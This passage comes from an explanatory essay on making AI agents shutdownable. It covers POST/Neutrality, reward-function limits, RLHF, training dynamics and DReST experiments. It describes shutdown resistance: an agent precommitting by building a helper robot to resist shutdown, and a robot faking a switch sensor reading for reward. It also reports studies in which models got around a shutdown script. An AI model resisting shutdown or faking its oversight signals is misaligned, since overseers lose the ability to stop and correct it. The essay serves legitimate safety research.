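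An agent that foresaw this might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself, and would then no longer satisfy POST. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. It can plan never to end up with the short trajectory worth 2, since it could have one worth 3. If it accepts the first swap, it then refuses the second. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect a present choice in this way. Thornley answers that designers only need to know whether an agent can choose this way, and that it clearly can.

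Sami Petersen, who has also derived Neutrality by a different route, noticed a side effect that he calls *trammelling*. After the first swap, the resolute agent reliably keeps a long trajectory over a short one, just as it would if it preferred the long one, so the gap in its preferences has closed, at least for that choice. If enough gaps closed, the agent might start acting as if it cared how long it stayed on.

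This worry applies to choices between definite lengths. If Thornley is right that a competent agent always gives every length some chance, it never faces such choices in use, and under Neutrality+ it has no preference gaps among the options it does face, so there are none for trades to close. The argument depends heavily on the agent never treating a length as impossible. A robot that rounded very small probabilities down to zero could still face the trader's offers.

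Neutral agents are also open to a different money pump, because they violate independence. Suppose a coin toss comes first. If it lands heads, the robot will shut down late with a total of 1. If it lands tails, it can allow or resist shutdown:

| After tails | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 80% chance, total 1 | 20% chance, total 6 |
| Resist | 20% chance, total 1 | 80% chance, total 5 |

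After tails, a neutral robot allows shutdown, because this gives a total of 6 rather than 5 if shutdown comes late, and the early totals are equal. Before the toss, however, it prefers a plan to resist. If it plans to allow shutdown, a late shutdown will usually mean that the coin landed heads, so the average total for late shutdown is (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 6)/0.6, or about 1.8. If it plans to resist, the average is (0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9, or about 2.8. The robot would therefore like to commit itself to resisting before the toss, perhaps by building a second robot that will resist for it.

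Soares and colleagues found a similar problem in utility indifference, where the agent built an arm to press its button on tails. Thornley gives three reasons to expect little trouble from it. First, an agent that can't bind itself in advance will allow shutdown. Second, an agent must give something up to bind itself, and designers can increase how much. With equal weights for the two lengths, our robot would give up at most about 0.47 units for the second robot. Third, a neutral agent won't give up anything extra to hide its actions, so people will probably notice and can shut it down.

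The second robot might itself resist shutdown. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an AI agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would also be neutral. To build a helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably need a new training process, which is harder to do and easier for people to detect.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that an agent must give up a lot to be safe in this way. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each possible length of its life, but ignores that it could make its life longer.

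His example uses a small grid in which an agent collects coins. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by moving onto a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral randomises between the short game and the long one, so it often misses a coin. This loss doesn't lower its score on the usual measure of usefulness, which compares the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. We can make the loss as large as we like by putting more coins within reach in the longer game.

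Thornley considers a similar analogy, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. You should pay if this makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, even though, whatever happens to the car, you would rather not have paid. This is because you prefer having paid and having an intact windscreen to having saved $10 and having a smashed one. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so its reasoning is valid. This answers the charge of irrationality, but not Thorstad's complaint about performance, which is that people often want an agent to prefer a longer life because it can do more good with it.

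In Thornley's own example, a robot can earn its user $1 by legal work or $2 by stealing. It has a 99% chance of staying on long enough to earn another $100 if it works, but only a 1% chance if it steals. On average, working earns the user $100 and stealing earns $3. A neutral robot that cares only about the user's balance still steals, because $2 is better than $1 if it shuts down early, and $102 is better than $101 if it shuts down late.

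Thornley's defence is that every method short of full alignment will sometimes lead to choices that people dislike, but people can at least shut down a neutral robot afterwards. They can then retrain it to care about not stealing. If this makes theft worth $2 less to the robot, legal work is better at both lengths, so the robot chooses it. Designers therefore have several attempts to get the robot's other preferences right, provided they get POST right the first time. This is a real advantage, although it doesn't help with a first mistake that nobody can undo.

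Neutral agents can be careful in other ways. Suppose a robot that collects litter can cross a busy road at once or wait until it is clear, and knows that it will receive the shutdown signal at step 5. If it crosses at once, there is a 50% chance that a car destroys it and it collects nothing. Otherwise it collects 1 unit at each of the first four steps, so it collects 2 units on average. If it waits, it loses only the first unit and collects 3. The length of a trajectory depends on when the signal comes, not on when the robot breaks down, so both options give trajectories of the same length and the robot waits because it expects to collect more.

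Long-term planning is harder to assess. The robot that invested to earn $3 tomorrow would also invest if it had a 99% chance of shutting down tonight, even though investing would then be worth 3 cents on average and taking the dollar would be worth $1. Armstrong's agents make the same mistake. Designers can give short trajectories more weight, which is better than having the robot act as if shutdown were impossible, but the robot won't adjust these weights when the real chance of shutdown changes.

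Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case we fail to build agents that always do what we want or that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. Thorstad doubts that the evidence for shutdown resistance is strong enough to justify sacrificing so much for protection. The size of the sacrifice depends heavily on the job. A robot that finishes each task within minutes loses very little by being neutral about when it shuts down, but one that runs a year-long experiment might let the experiment fail because it wouldn't give up anything to prevent an early shutdown.

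## What a reward function can say about options

Several of the robots so far receive a bonus of 2 for a working off-switch. Designers who train a robot have to deliver this bonus through a reward function, which gives the numerical score that training pushes the agent to increase. A reward function can usually depend on much less than a utility function can, because it is limited to its inputs, while a utility function can depend on anything we write into an outcome.

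### Markov rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states and takes an action in each one. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function is *Markov* if the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Training is meant to produce a policy with a high expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

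*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks. In its simplest example, an agent passes through two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. The task is to take each action once, in either order. Suppose actions 1 and 2 earn p and q in the first state, and s and t in the second. The two acceptable policies earn p + t and q + s, and the two unacceptable ones earn p + s and q + t. Both pairs add up to p + q + s + t, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The earlier proof that valuing an overseer's choice violates separability uses the same argument.

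Another of their examples is the task of always walking in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward function. Random sets may not resemble anything people want, though, so this result doesn't show how often designers will have the problem.

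The two-state example can be solved by adding memory. If the second state records the first action, the reward function can assign 1 to a second action that differs from it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general method of this kind, the reward machine, which stores just enough of the past to make a reward Markov again. But the value of a switch that nobody presses depends on what could have happened, which a record of past events doesn't include.

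*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a result by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences over policies only if they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth condition about timing. This rules out POST-agents, whose incomplete preferences violate the completeness condition. It also rules out a robot that gives keeping its shutdown switch strict priority over any amount of output, because that priority violates continuity.

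### Categorical and modal facts

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply the philosophical distinction between categorical and modal facts to this problem. Categorical facts are about what is the case, such as that the Eiffel Tower is brown, while modal facts are about what could, must or can't be the case, such as that the tower could have been a different colour. The modal claim "nothing can travel faster than light" is stronger than the categorical claim "nothing travels faster than light".

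Ordinary rewards depend on what actually happens, but many natural instructions are modal, meaning that they concern what could happen. Skalse and Abate's main example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever going back.

A modal reward function M(s, a, τ) takes the state s, the action a and the transition function τ as inputs. Because τ determines which states the agent can reach from each state, M can give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start.

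Their theorem has two parts:

1. In any single environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies in the same way as the modal one.
2. No ordinary reward function does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*.

The first part holds because, for a fixed τ, we can compute M(s, a, τ) for each state and action and use the values as an ordinary reward. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous": M is vacuous if a single ordinary reward function ranks policies the same way as M in every environment. A vacuous reward may still vary with τ. For example, a reward function that doubles every reward in buildings with a back door is vacuous, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is better.

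We can't use the theorem to tell which instructions are vacuous, so we have to check each one. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can enter a storeroom or a workshop. In building 1 the storeroom door locks behind it, and in building 2 the workshop door does. The robot loses 1 if it enters a room it can't leave.

| Policy | Modal reward in building 1 | Modal reward in building 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the storeroom and stay there | −1 | 0 |
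| Enter the workshop and stay there | 0 | −1 |

A robot that stays in a room never tries the door, so each policy produces the same states and actions in both buildings. An ordinary reward function therefore gives each policy the same total in both, and can't reverse the policies' order from one building to the other. The modal reward does reverse it, so the instruction is not vacuous.

An ordinary reward could still keep the robot out of rooms that lock if the robot had work to do in the hall later. The robot would then value the way back because it is useful, like the robot in Case A. The modal instruction applies even when the robot has no reason to return.

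An ordinary reward would be enough if the state recorded which building the robot was in, because both buildings would then be parts of one larger environment. If designers know all the possible environments and there are finitely many, they can also use an algorithm by Abel and colleagues, which finds a single reward function that expresses a task in all of them, if one exists. In our example, no single reward function expresses the task in both buildings.

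Skalse and Abate think that matching the modal reward in one environment is not enough. To do so, designers would have to list every state from which the agent can get back, but the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks in environments that nobody has mapped.

Their standard is strict: the ordinary reward must rank *all* policies correctly. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too. If we only need one particular policy to rank first, and it always takes the same action in the same state, we can give a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other. But then the designers must already know the right action in every state, which requires knowing which doors lock.

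Even this easier standard excludes policies that choose at random. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is a best policy under some Markov reward, always playing rock is just as good. So a Markov reward can't make random choice the only best policy, which is what POST requires between different trajectory-lengths. The DReST reward avoids this problem because it depends on the agent's earlier choices.

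### The cut wire

Suppose a robot works for three hours on Monday and produces 3 units an hour. That night a rat gnaws through the wire behind the robot's shutdown button. On Tuesday the robot works exactly as it did before, and nobody presses the button on either day. The state records the time, the output and whether anyone is pressing the button.

| | Monday, wire intact | Tuesday, wire cut |
|---|---|---|
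| What happens | 3 hours of work, no press | 3 hours of work, no press |
| Reward for output | 9 | 9 |
| What a press would have done | Stopped the robot | Nothing |
| Modal reward with a bonus of 2 | 11 | 9 |

Any score that we calculate from the trajectory alone is the same on both days, even if it depends on the whole history, so a reward machine wouldn't help. A modal reward can be higher on Monday because the transition functions differ. On Monday a press leads to the stopped state whatever the robot does, and on Tuesday it doesn't. The modal reward gives the same values, 11 and 9, as Bradley and Stefánsson's theory of counterfactual desirability.

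An ordinary reward can still penalise the robot for cutting the wire itself, because the cutting is part of the trajectory. But this penalty gives the robot no reason to mend a wire that a rat has cut, and Soares and colleagues' list of requirements includes repair. If repairs are rewarded, the robot could cut the wire and mend it over and over. Abel and Ho describe the same problem for a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best plan is to alternate between slowing down and improving. A penalty of 2 for each cut and a reward of 2 for each repair would remove the robot's gain from this cycle. However, the reward would also need to depend on whether the wire was broken before the "repair", and the state doesn't record this.

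Another example from Abel and colleagues is even closer to the shutdown problem. Two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward function can rank one above the other. If nobody ever presses the shutdown button, the agent never reaches the state in which it is being pressed. A robot that would stop in that state and a robot that would carry on therefore earn the same reward, even if the penalty for carrying on is 1,000. If the chance of a press is one in a thousand, the robot that would carry on has an expected loss of 1.

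A modal reward wouldn't distinguish these two robots either. The transition function gives the result of each action, but not which action the robot would choose. If the switch cuts the power, a press stops the robot whatever it chooses, so the transition function is enough to determine whether the robot can be stopped. If the switch sends a signal that the robot can ignore, we also need to know the robot's policy, which is not an input to M.

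Designers can work around this by pressing the button occasionally as a test. In Case B, disconnecting the switch gains the robot 1 unit of output. Suppose it gains this much every day, and someone tests the button on a random 1% of days. Ignoring the output lost in the tests, staying connected then earns more expected reward under an ordinary reward function if the penalty for failing a test exceeds 100 units. On test days, the modal fact of whether the button would work becomes a categorical fact about whether it did. The method fails if the robot can predict the tests, because it can then connect the switch only on those days.

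### Rewarding a sensor reading

The designers could instead add the condition of the switch to the state, so that Monday and Tuesday look different. In practice this means installing a sensor and paying the bonus of 2 whenever it reads "connected". In Case B, a robot that can tamper with the sensor has three options:

| Option | Output | Sensor reading | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch connected | 9 | Connected | 11 |
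| Disconnect the switch | 10 | Disconnected | 10 |
| Disconnect the switch and fake the reading | 10 | Connected | 12 |

The robot gets the most reward by faking the reading. A larger bonus doesn't change this, because it raises the first and third rewards equally. With a bonus of 50, they are 59 and 60. The robot leaves the switch connected only if faking the reading carries a penalty larger than the 1 unit gained by doing so.

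The reading can also be wrong without any tampering. If the sensor checks only the stretch of wire next to the button and the wire breaks further along, the robot will keep collecting the bonus and have no reason to look for the break. Designers can make both problems less likely by adding sensors or hiding them from the robot, but the reward still depends on their readings.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way for an agent to learn what is possible without a special sensor. The agent learns its main task along with one or more side tasks, which they call affordances. For "always be able to return", the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering the start state. The agent estimates how well it *could* do at this side task from its current state, and this estimate affects its main reward. For instance, we could multiply the main reward by a factor that is 0 when the agent can't get back and approaches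 1 when it can return easily and often. The agent would then get no reward for working in a room it couldn't leave.

They expect this method to work but didn't implement it. It also measures the wrong options for our purposes. If the side task is to reach the stopped state, a robot that can switch itself off will score well even when its overseer's button doesn't work, because the method estimates what the robot could do and a shutdown option belongs to someone else. They acknowledge a similar gap. Their method arguably can't express "never enter a state where you would be unable to receive a feedback signal", an instruction that they note only makes sense when there is more than one agent.

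### Rewards learned from human judgements

Developers of chatbots usually don't write a reward function by hand. They show people a prompt with two possible answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way of fitting the reward model, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

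1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. If A's score leads B's by d, the odds of A over B are e^d, so they depend only on the scores of these two answers. This also holds for longer lists, where an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Adding a third answer lowers the probabilities of the first two but leaves their ratio unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

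It is stronger than the menu-independence discussed so far. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If all three guesses are available, the dog lovers should pick "dog", and the cat lovers should split evenly between the other two. Adding "feline" therefore changes the odds of "dog" over "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody's preferences have changed. With equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick each guess one third of the time.

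We can adapt another of their examples to the off-switch. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer plans that keep the switch connected, and 40% prefer plans that disconnect it. If they compare one plan of each kind, the reward model correctly gives the connected plan a higher score, by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Now suppose they choose from two nearly identical connected plans and one disconnected plan. The majority splits its votes evenly, so the connected plans get 30% each and the disconnected plan gets 40%, and the reward model now gives the disconnected plan a higher score, by ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29.

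Xu and colleagues found this reversal with a real reward model. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers to a single question, and simulated annotators who picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each comparison had one answer from each system, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance. They say the problem is "not pronounced" with pairs, which developers use most often. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that developers need rankings of at least three answers to learn how many annotators hold each kind of preference. The usual formula can get preferences wrong when it is applied to these longer lists.

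### Writing the options into the prompt

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one limitation of Bradley-Terry models is that they give an answer the same reward whatever alternatives were available. This is true only of alternatives that the prompt leaves out.

Suppose annotators prefer the careful work plan to the brisk one when those are the only options, but prefer the brisk plan when the robot could also disconnect its switch. If the prompt is just "choose a work plan" and half of the comparisons come from each situation, each plan wins half the time. The reward model then gives the two plans equal scores, which is wrong in both situations.

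If the prompt also lists the robot's options, two different lists make two different prompts. The formula only compares answers to the same prompt, so the careful plan can score higher for one prompt and the brisk plan for the other. For any given prompt, the odds between two answers still don't depend on which other answers the annotators saw.

The reward model can now fit any pattern of choices across menus, including patterns nobody would want, which is the emptiness problem again. Its output for a menu that no annotator has seen depends on how its training generalises.

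Scores don't have to depend on the menu to represent a robot that protects its overseer's options, as long as the answers describe what happens to the switch. If "9 units, switch connected" has a score of 11 and "10 units, switch disconnected" has a score of 10, the formula predicts that annotators will pick the connected plan 73% of the time. The formula can represent the value of a shutdown option this way, provided the annotators know about the switch. If they see only the output, they will prefer 10 units to 9, and the reward model will learn to favour disconnecting.

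When the robot writes the description, it works like the sensor. If a plan disconnects the switch but reports it as connected, the annotators think the plan makes 10 units and leaves the switch working, so they score it higher than the honest plan that makes 9.

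## What training does to a value placed on the shutdown option

Even if designers reward robots for keeping a working off-switch, and no robot can get the reward by faking one, training may still fail to produce a robot that values the switch. The robot has to learn the value, keep it while people train it to do other things, and act on it in situations that training never included. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. A robot may learn to leave its switch connected, then lose the habit when a new owner trains it to save electricity. Or it may keep the habit in the factory where it was trained but not in a warehouse.

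### A habit with one parameter

We can work out exactly what training does to a very simple robot that faces only Case B. It keeps its switch connected with probability q and disconnects it otherwise. Training can't set q directly. Instead it adjusts a parameter t, where

q = sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If t is 0, q is 50%, and if t is 3, q is about 95%.

The robot earns 9 + b for keeping the switch connected, where b is a bonus, and 10 for disconnecting it. Its expected reward is therefore q(9 + b) + 10(1 − q), or 10 + q(b − 1). Gradient-based training moves a parameter in the direction that raises expected reward, by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope here is

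q(1 − q)(b − 1).

Training strengthens the habit if the bonus is above 1 and weakens it if the bonus is below 1. The habit reduces output by one unit, so without a bonus the slope is −q(1 − q) and training removes the habit.

The factor q(1 − q) determines the speed of training. With a bonus of 2, the slope is 0.25 when q is 50%, but only about 0.01 when q is 1%. If each training step adds the slope to t, raising q to 50% takes about 110 steps from 1% and about 1,000 steps from 0.1%.

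In practice, training has to estimate the slope from what the robot does. Suppose the robot makes 32 attempts at a time, and training compares each reward with the average of the others. If q is 0.1%, the robot never keeps the switch in about 97% of these batches. All 32 rewards are then equal, so training changes nothing. A larger bonus doesn't help in these batches, because the robot never earns it.

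*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found this problem in language-model agents that had to decide, after failures, whether to abandon a familiar action for another. Reinforcement learning generally improved their decisions, making them change actions more often when this helped and less often when it didn't. But when changing was rare in the data the models first learned from, they didn't discover it during reinforcement learning, which made it rarer still. Designers who want a robot to value its switch may therefore have to train it first on examples of robots keeping their switches connected, and only then add the bonus.

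### Keeping the habit during later training

Suppose q has reached 99%, and a new owner trains the robot on output alone. After about 110 steps, q falls to 50%, and after about 110 more, it falls to 1%. If q starts at 99.9%, it takes about 1,000 steps to fall to 50%. A strong habit is slow to disappear, just as a rare one is slow to develop, because a robot that almost never disconnects its switch rarely gets the higher reward for doing so.

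Later training may also include few choices about the switch. If such a choice arises in a fraction f of training runs, we multiply the slope by f. If it never arises, the slope is zero, and this training neither strengthens the habit nor removes it.

But a zero slope protects the habit only if nothing else affects t. In a neural network, the same parameters influence many kinds of behaviour. Suppose t = w − v, where w is the robot's attachment to its switch and v is its general tendency to save power. If w is 3 and v is 1, the robot keeps the switch connected 88% of the time. Training it to save power on jobs that don't involve the switch might raise v to 4. The robot would then keep the switch connected only 27% of the time, even though its training never rewarded disconnecting it.

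The new owner can prevent this by continuing to give the bonus. They can give it in only some of the runs that include the choice, but then, as with random tests of the button, the bonus has to be larger and the robot must be unable to predict when it will come.

### Interruptions during training

Early research on learning and shutdown instead examined whether interrupting an agent during training teaches it to avoid interruption. Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering parts through a corridor past its overseer's desk and 8 for delivering them by a longer route. The overseer stops half of its trips through the corridor, and those trips earn nothing. If the robot learns from the average result, it will value the corridor at 5 and take the longer route.

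Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for algorithms that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property, and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, needs only a small change. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if it does something else. If the overseer makes the robot stop in the corridor, a Q-learner records that stopping there is worth 0 and going on is worth 10. It still values the corridor at 10 and keeps using it. Unmodified Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took next, so it values the corridor at 5.

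Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the question to other ways of overriding an agent's actions. The choice of algorithm also mattered in a 2017 experiment by Leike and colleagues, which Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Rainbow, an agent that uses a form of Q-learning, allowed people to shut it down, while another agent, A2C, learned to resist shutdown. A2C adjusts its policy directly, as training does with our one-parameter robot, and Orseau and Armstrong's method doesn't work for algorithms of this type.

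Even where the method works, it only stops interruptions from distorting what the robot learns about its task. A Q-learner in Case B will learn a value of 10 for disconnecting the switch and 9 for keeping it, so it will disconnect the switch.

### Situations that training never included

The one-parameter robot has a habit but no goal. A more capable agent may learn a goal, and many goals can fit the same training. Suppose that during training, a lamp beside the switch was lit whenever the switch worked. A robot that values a working switch and one that values a lit lamp would have behaved identically. In a new building, where the lamp stays lit after someone cuts the switch's wire, only the first robot has a reason to mend the wire.

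Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

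Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get from there to any state it visited in training, so training hasn't determined the reward of any state it can reach. They also assume that the agent has learned a random goal from those compatible with its training.

For example, suppose a robot can shut down or go to one of three rooms, which it can revisit as often as it likes. Its goal assigns a reward of 6 to one of these four states and 0 to the others. The robot does best by shutting down under one of the four possible goals and by carrying on under the other three, so it carries on with a probability of 75%.

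The proof extends this to other rewards by swapping the rewards of two states. Let T be the reward for the shutdown state, which the agent can enter only once, and R the reward for a room that it can revisit. Let V be the expected number of visits to the room, with later visits counting for less. If the agent is patient enough, V is greater than 1. A goal that favours shutdown must have T at least as great as V × R, so T is greater than R. If we swap the two rewards, going to the room is worth V × T and shutting down is worth only R, so the new goal favours carrying on. The new goal is also compatible with training, because the swap changes no reward that the agent received during it.

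With n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on, which is at least 90% for nine rooms.

The theorem is about whether an agent shuts itself down, not whether it keeps a shutdown option open. It counts a robot that goes to one of the rooms with its switch connected as avoiding shutdown, although its overseer could still stop it. But the same reasoning is a problem for any value that training does not determine in new situations. Nayebi's bound on failures avoids this problem only by assuming that the learned scores are nearly correct in every possible history.

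Thorstad rejects the premise that all compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines someone coming across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away, but the number of options hardly affects the probability that they will walk away, because they have learned from other situations that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent might work out that it should honour shutdown requests in a place it has never seen.

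This is a strong objection to the 90% figure, and Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like to relax. If training makes the goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of its n counterparts, that goal has probability w/(w + n). With nine rooms, this is 10% if w is 1 and 90% if w is 81. We can get n from the theorem, but we need evidence about real systems to estimate w.

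Thorstad discusses mixed evidence on whether models resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers also told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad takes this as a reason to doubt that shutdown resistance is widespread when requests are clear. These results also show that a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation can depend heavily on a sentence or two of instructions.

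### Rewarding a random choice of length

Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) trains agents to satisfy POST, so that they have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. It has a practical advantage over a bonus for a working shutdown switch, because a training system can easily observe how long a trajectory lasted.

Thornley and colleagues tested it on small grids like the one in Thorstad's example, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward for a coin of value c is

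λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, N is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The factor containing λ reduces the reward for a length the agent has chosen often.

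With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the factor is 1 for the first run. After ten short runs, it is 0.59 for another short run and 1.69 for a long one. Suppose an agent plays 64 runs and always collects as much as it can. Its total reward is about 19 if it always chooses the short length. Its expected total is about 53 if it chooses the short length 90% of the time, and about 67 if it chooses each length half the time.

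An agent that could count its runs would do better still by playing 32 short runs followed by 32 long ones, for a total reward of about 102. The method therefore depends on the agent being unable to tell one run from another. With that restriction, Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected total reward has the best possible scores for what they call USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY.

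USEFULNESS is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. NEUTRALITY measures how random the choice of length is. It is the Shannon entropy of the lengths:

NEUTRALITY = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90/10 split scores 0.47 and a fixed choice scores 0. A score of 0.5 sounds halfway to neutral, but it means that the agent chooses one length about 89% of the time.

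In the main experiment, each run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed the button, which added four more. An agent with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and then collected the most valuable coin. The DReST agent pressed it about half the time. When it did, it collected the same coin as the ordinary agent, and when it didn't, it collected the most valuable coin within reach. It also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agent.

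These agents stored a separate policy for each state of a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used the standard algorithms PPO and A2C to train neural networks on many grids, then tested the networks on new ones.

| Agent and test | Reward | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, same grid | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Simple agent, same grid | DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |
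| PPO, new grids | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new grids | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new grids | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new grids | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

On new grids, DReST agents scored higher on USEFULNESS than ordinary agents, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so they suggest that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely. But USEFULNESS does not count what an agent could have collected by running longer, which is the performance loss Thorstad complained about.

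A designer may not know m in a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the division by m, keeping one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 as long as the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough to keep the choice somewhat random.

### Language models and DReST

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models with DReST. They gave each model written scenarios in which it chose when to be shut down and how well to do its work. In one scenario, an analysis for an economist could score 5 or 3 if shutdown came after 50,000 steps, and 9 or 7 if it came after 100,000. A model that satisfies POST picks randomly between the 5 and the 9.

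The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their results. A model that always picks the first option seems to choose at random if the order changes between questions. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. The corrected results, reported on 7 October 2026, cover four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

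After DReST training, NEUTRALITY on new kinds of task was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. The highest score is close to the limit, because even a perfectly random model would score only about 0.90 under the estimation method used. USEFULNESS was at least 0.99. Nearly all of the randomness remained when the researchers compared answers to questions that listed the options in the same order.

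Choosing randomly between definite lengths is only a means to Neutrality. The researchers tested for Neutrality itself with 500 questions like the earlier 65/35 case, in which a costly action, such as writing a runtime-management script, makes late shutdown more likely. A neutral model should always decline. The models had no training on questions involving probabilities. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models took the action. The last two columns cover another 300 questions, in which the action raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

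| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | DReST | Ordinary, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4 | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

Models trained with DReST accepted a loss to influence shutdown less often than models given ordinary fine-tuning, by 5 to 20 percentage points in the main test and by 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain. DReST moved the models towards Neutrality but left them far from it, as they still accepted a loss to influence shutdown in 66% to 93% of their answers to the main test.

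The control questions mostly count against the possibility that DReST just made every answer more random. When an action improved the score for at least one shutdown time and lowered it for neither, the DReST models took it in 95% to 100% of answers. When an action lowered both the expected score and the score for each time, they took it in 3% to 8%. They almost never accepted a lower score to be shut down earlier (0.1% to 2.4%). In two of the models, DReST also brought the rate below 50% when the gain was small, whereas randomness alone would only move it towards 50%.

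Training probably still adds some randomness. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the share of answers that took a beneficial chance of earlier shutdown fell from about 99% to 92%. Cullen and colleagues also tried to match the trained Qwen model's randomness in an untrained one by changing how it samples words. This hardly affected the untrained model's choices about shutdown, but they never fully matched the randomness, so the comparison is incomplete.

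The results also bear on the step from POST to Neutrality, which assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between prospects when it has no preference between them. Thornley and colleagues expected training to make advanced agents behave this way. The four language models do choose randomly between definite shutdown times, but when the time is uncertain they usually give something up to change the odds. More capable models might be more consistent, but the experiment doesn't test that.

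DReST also doesn't give an agent any reason to value its off-switch, since even a perfectly neutral robot disconnects the switch in Case B unless its task score includes a bonus for keeping it.

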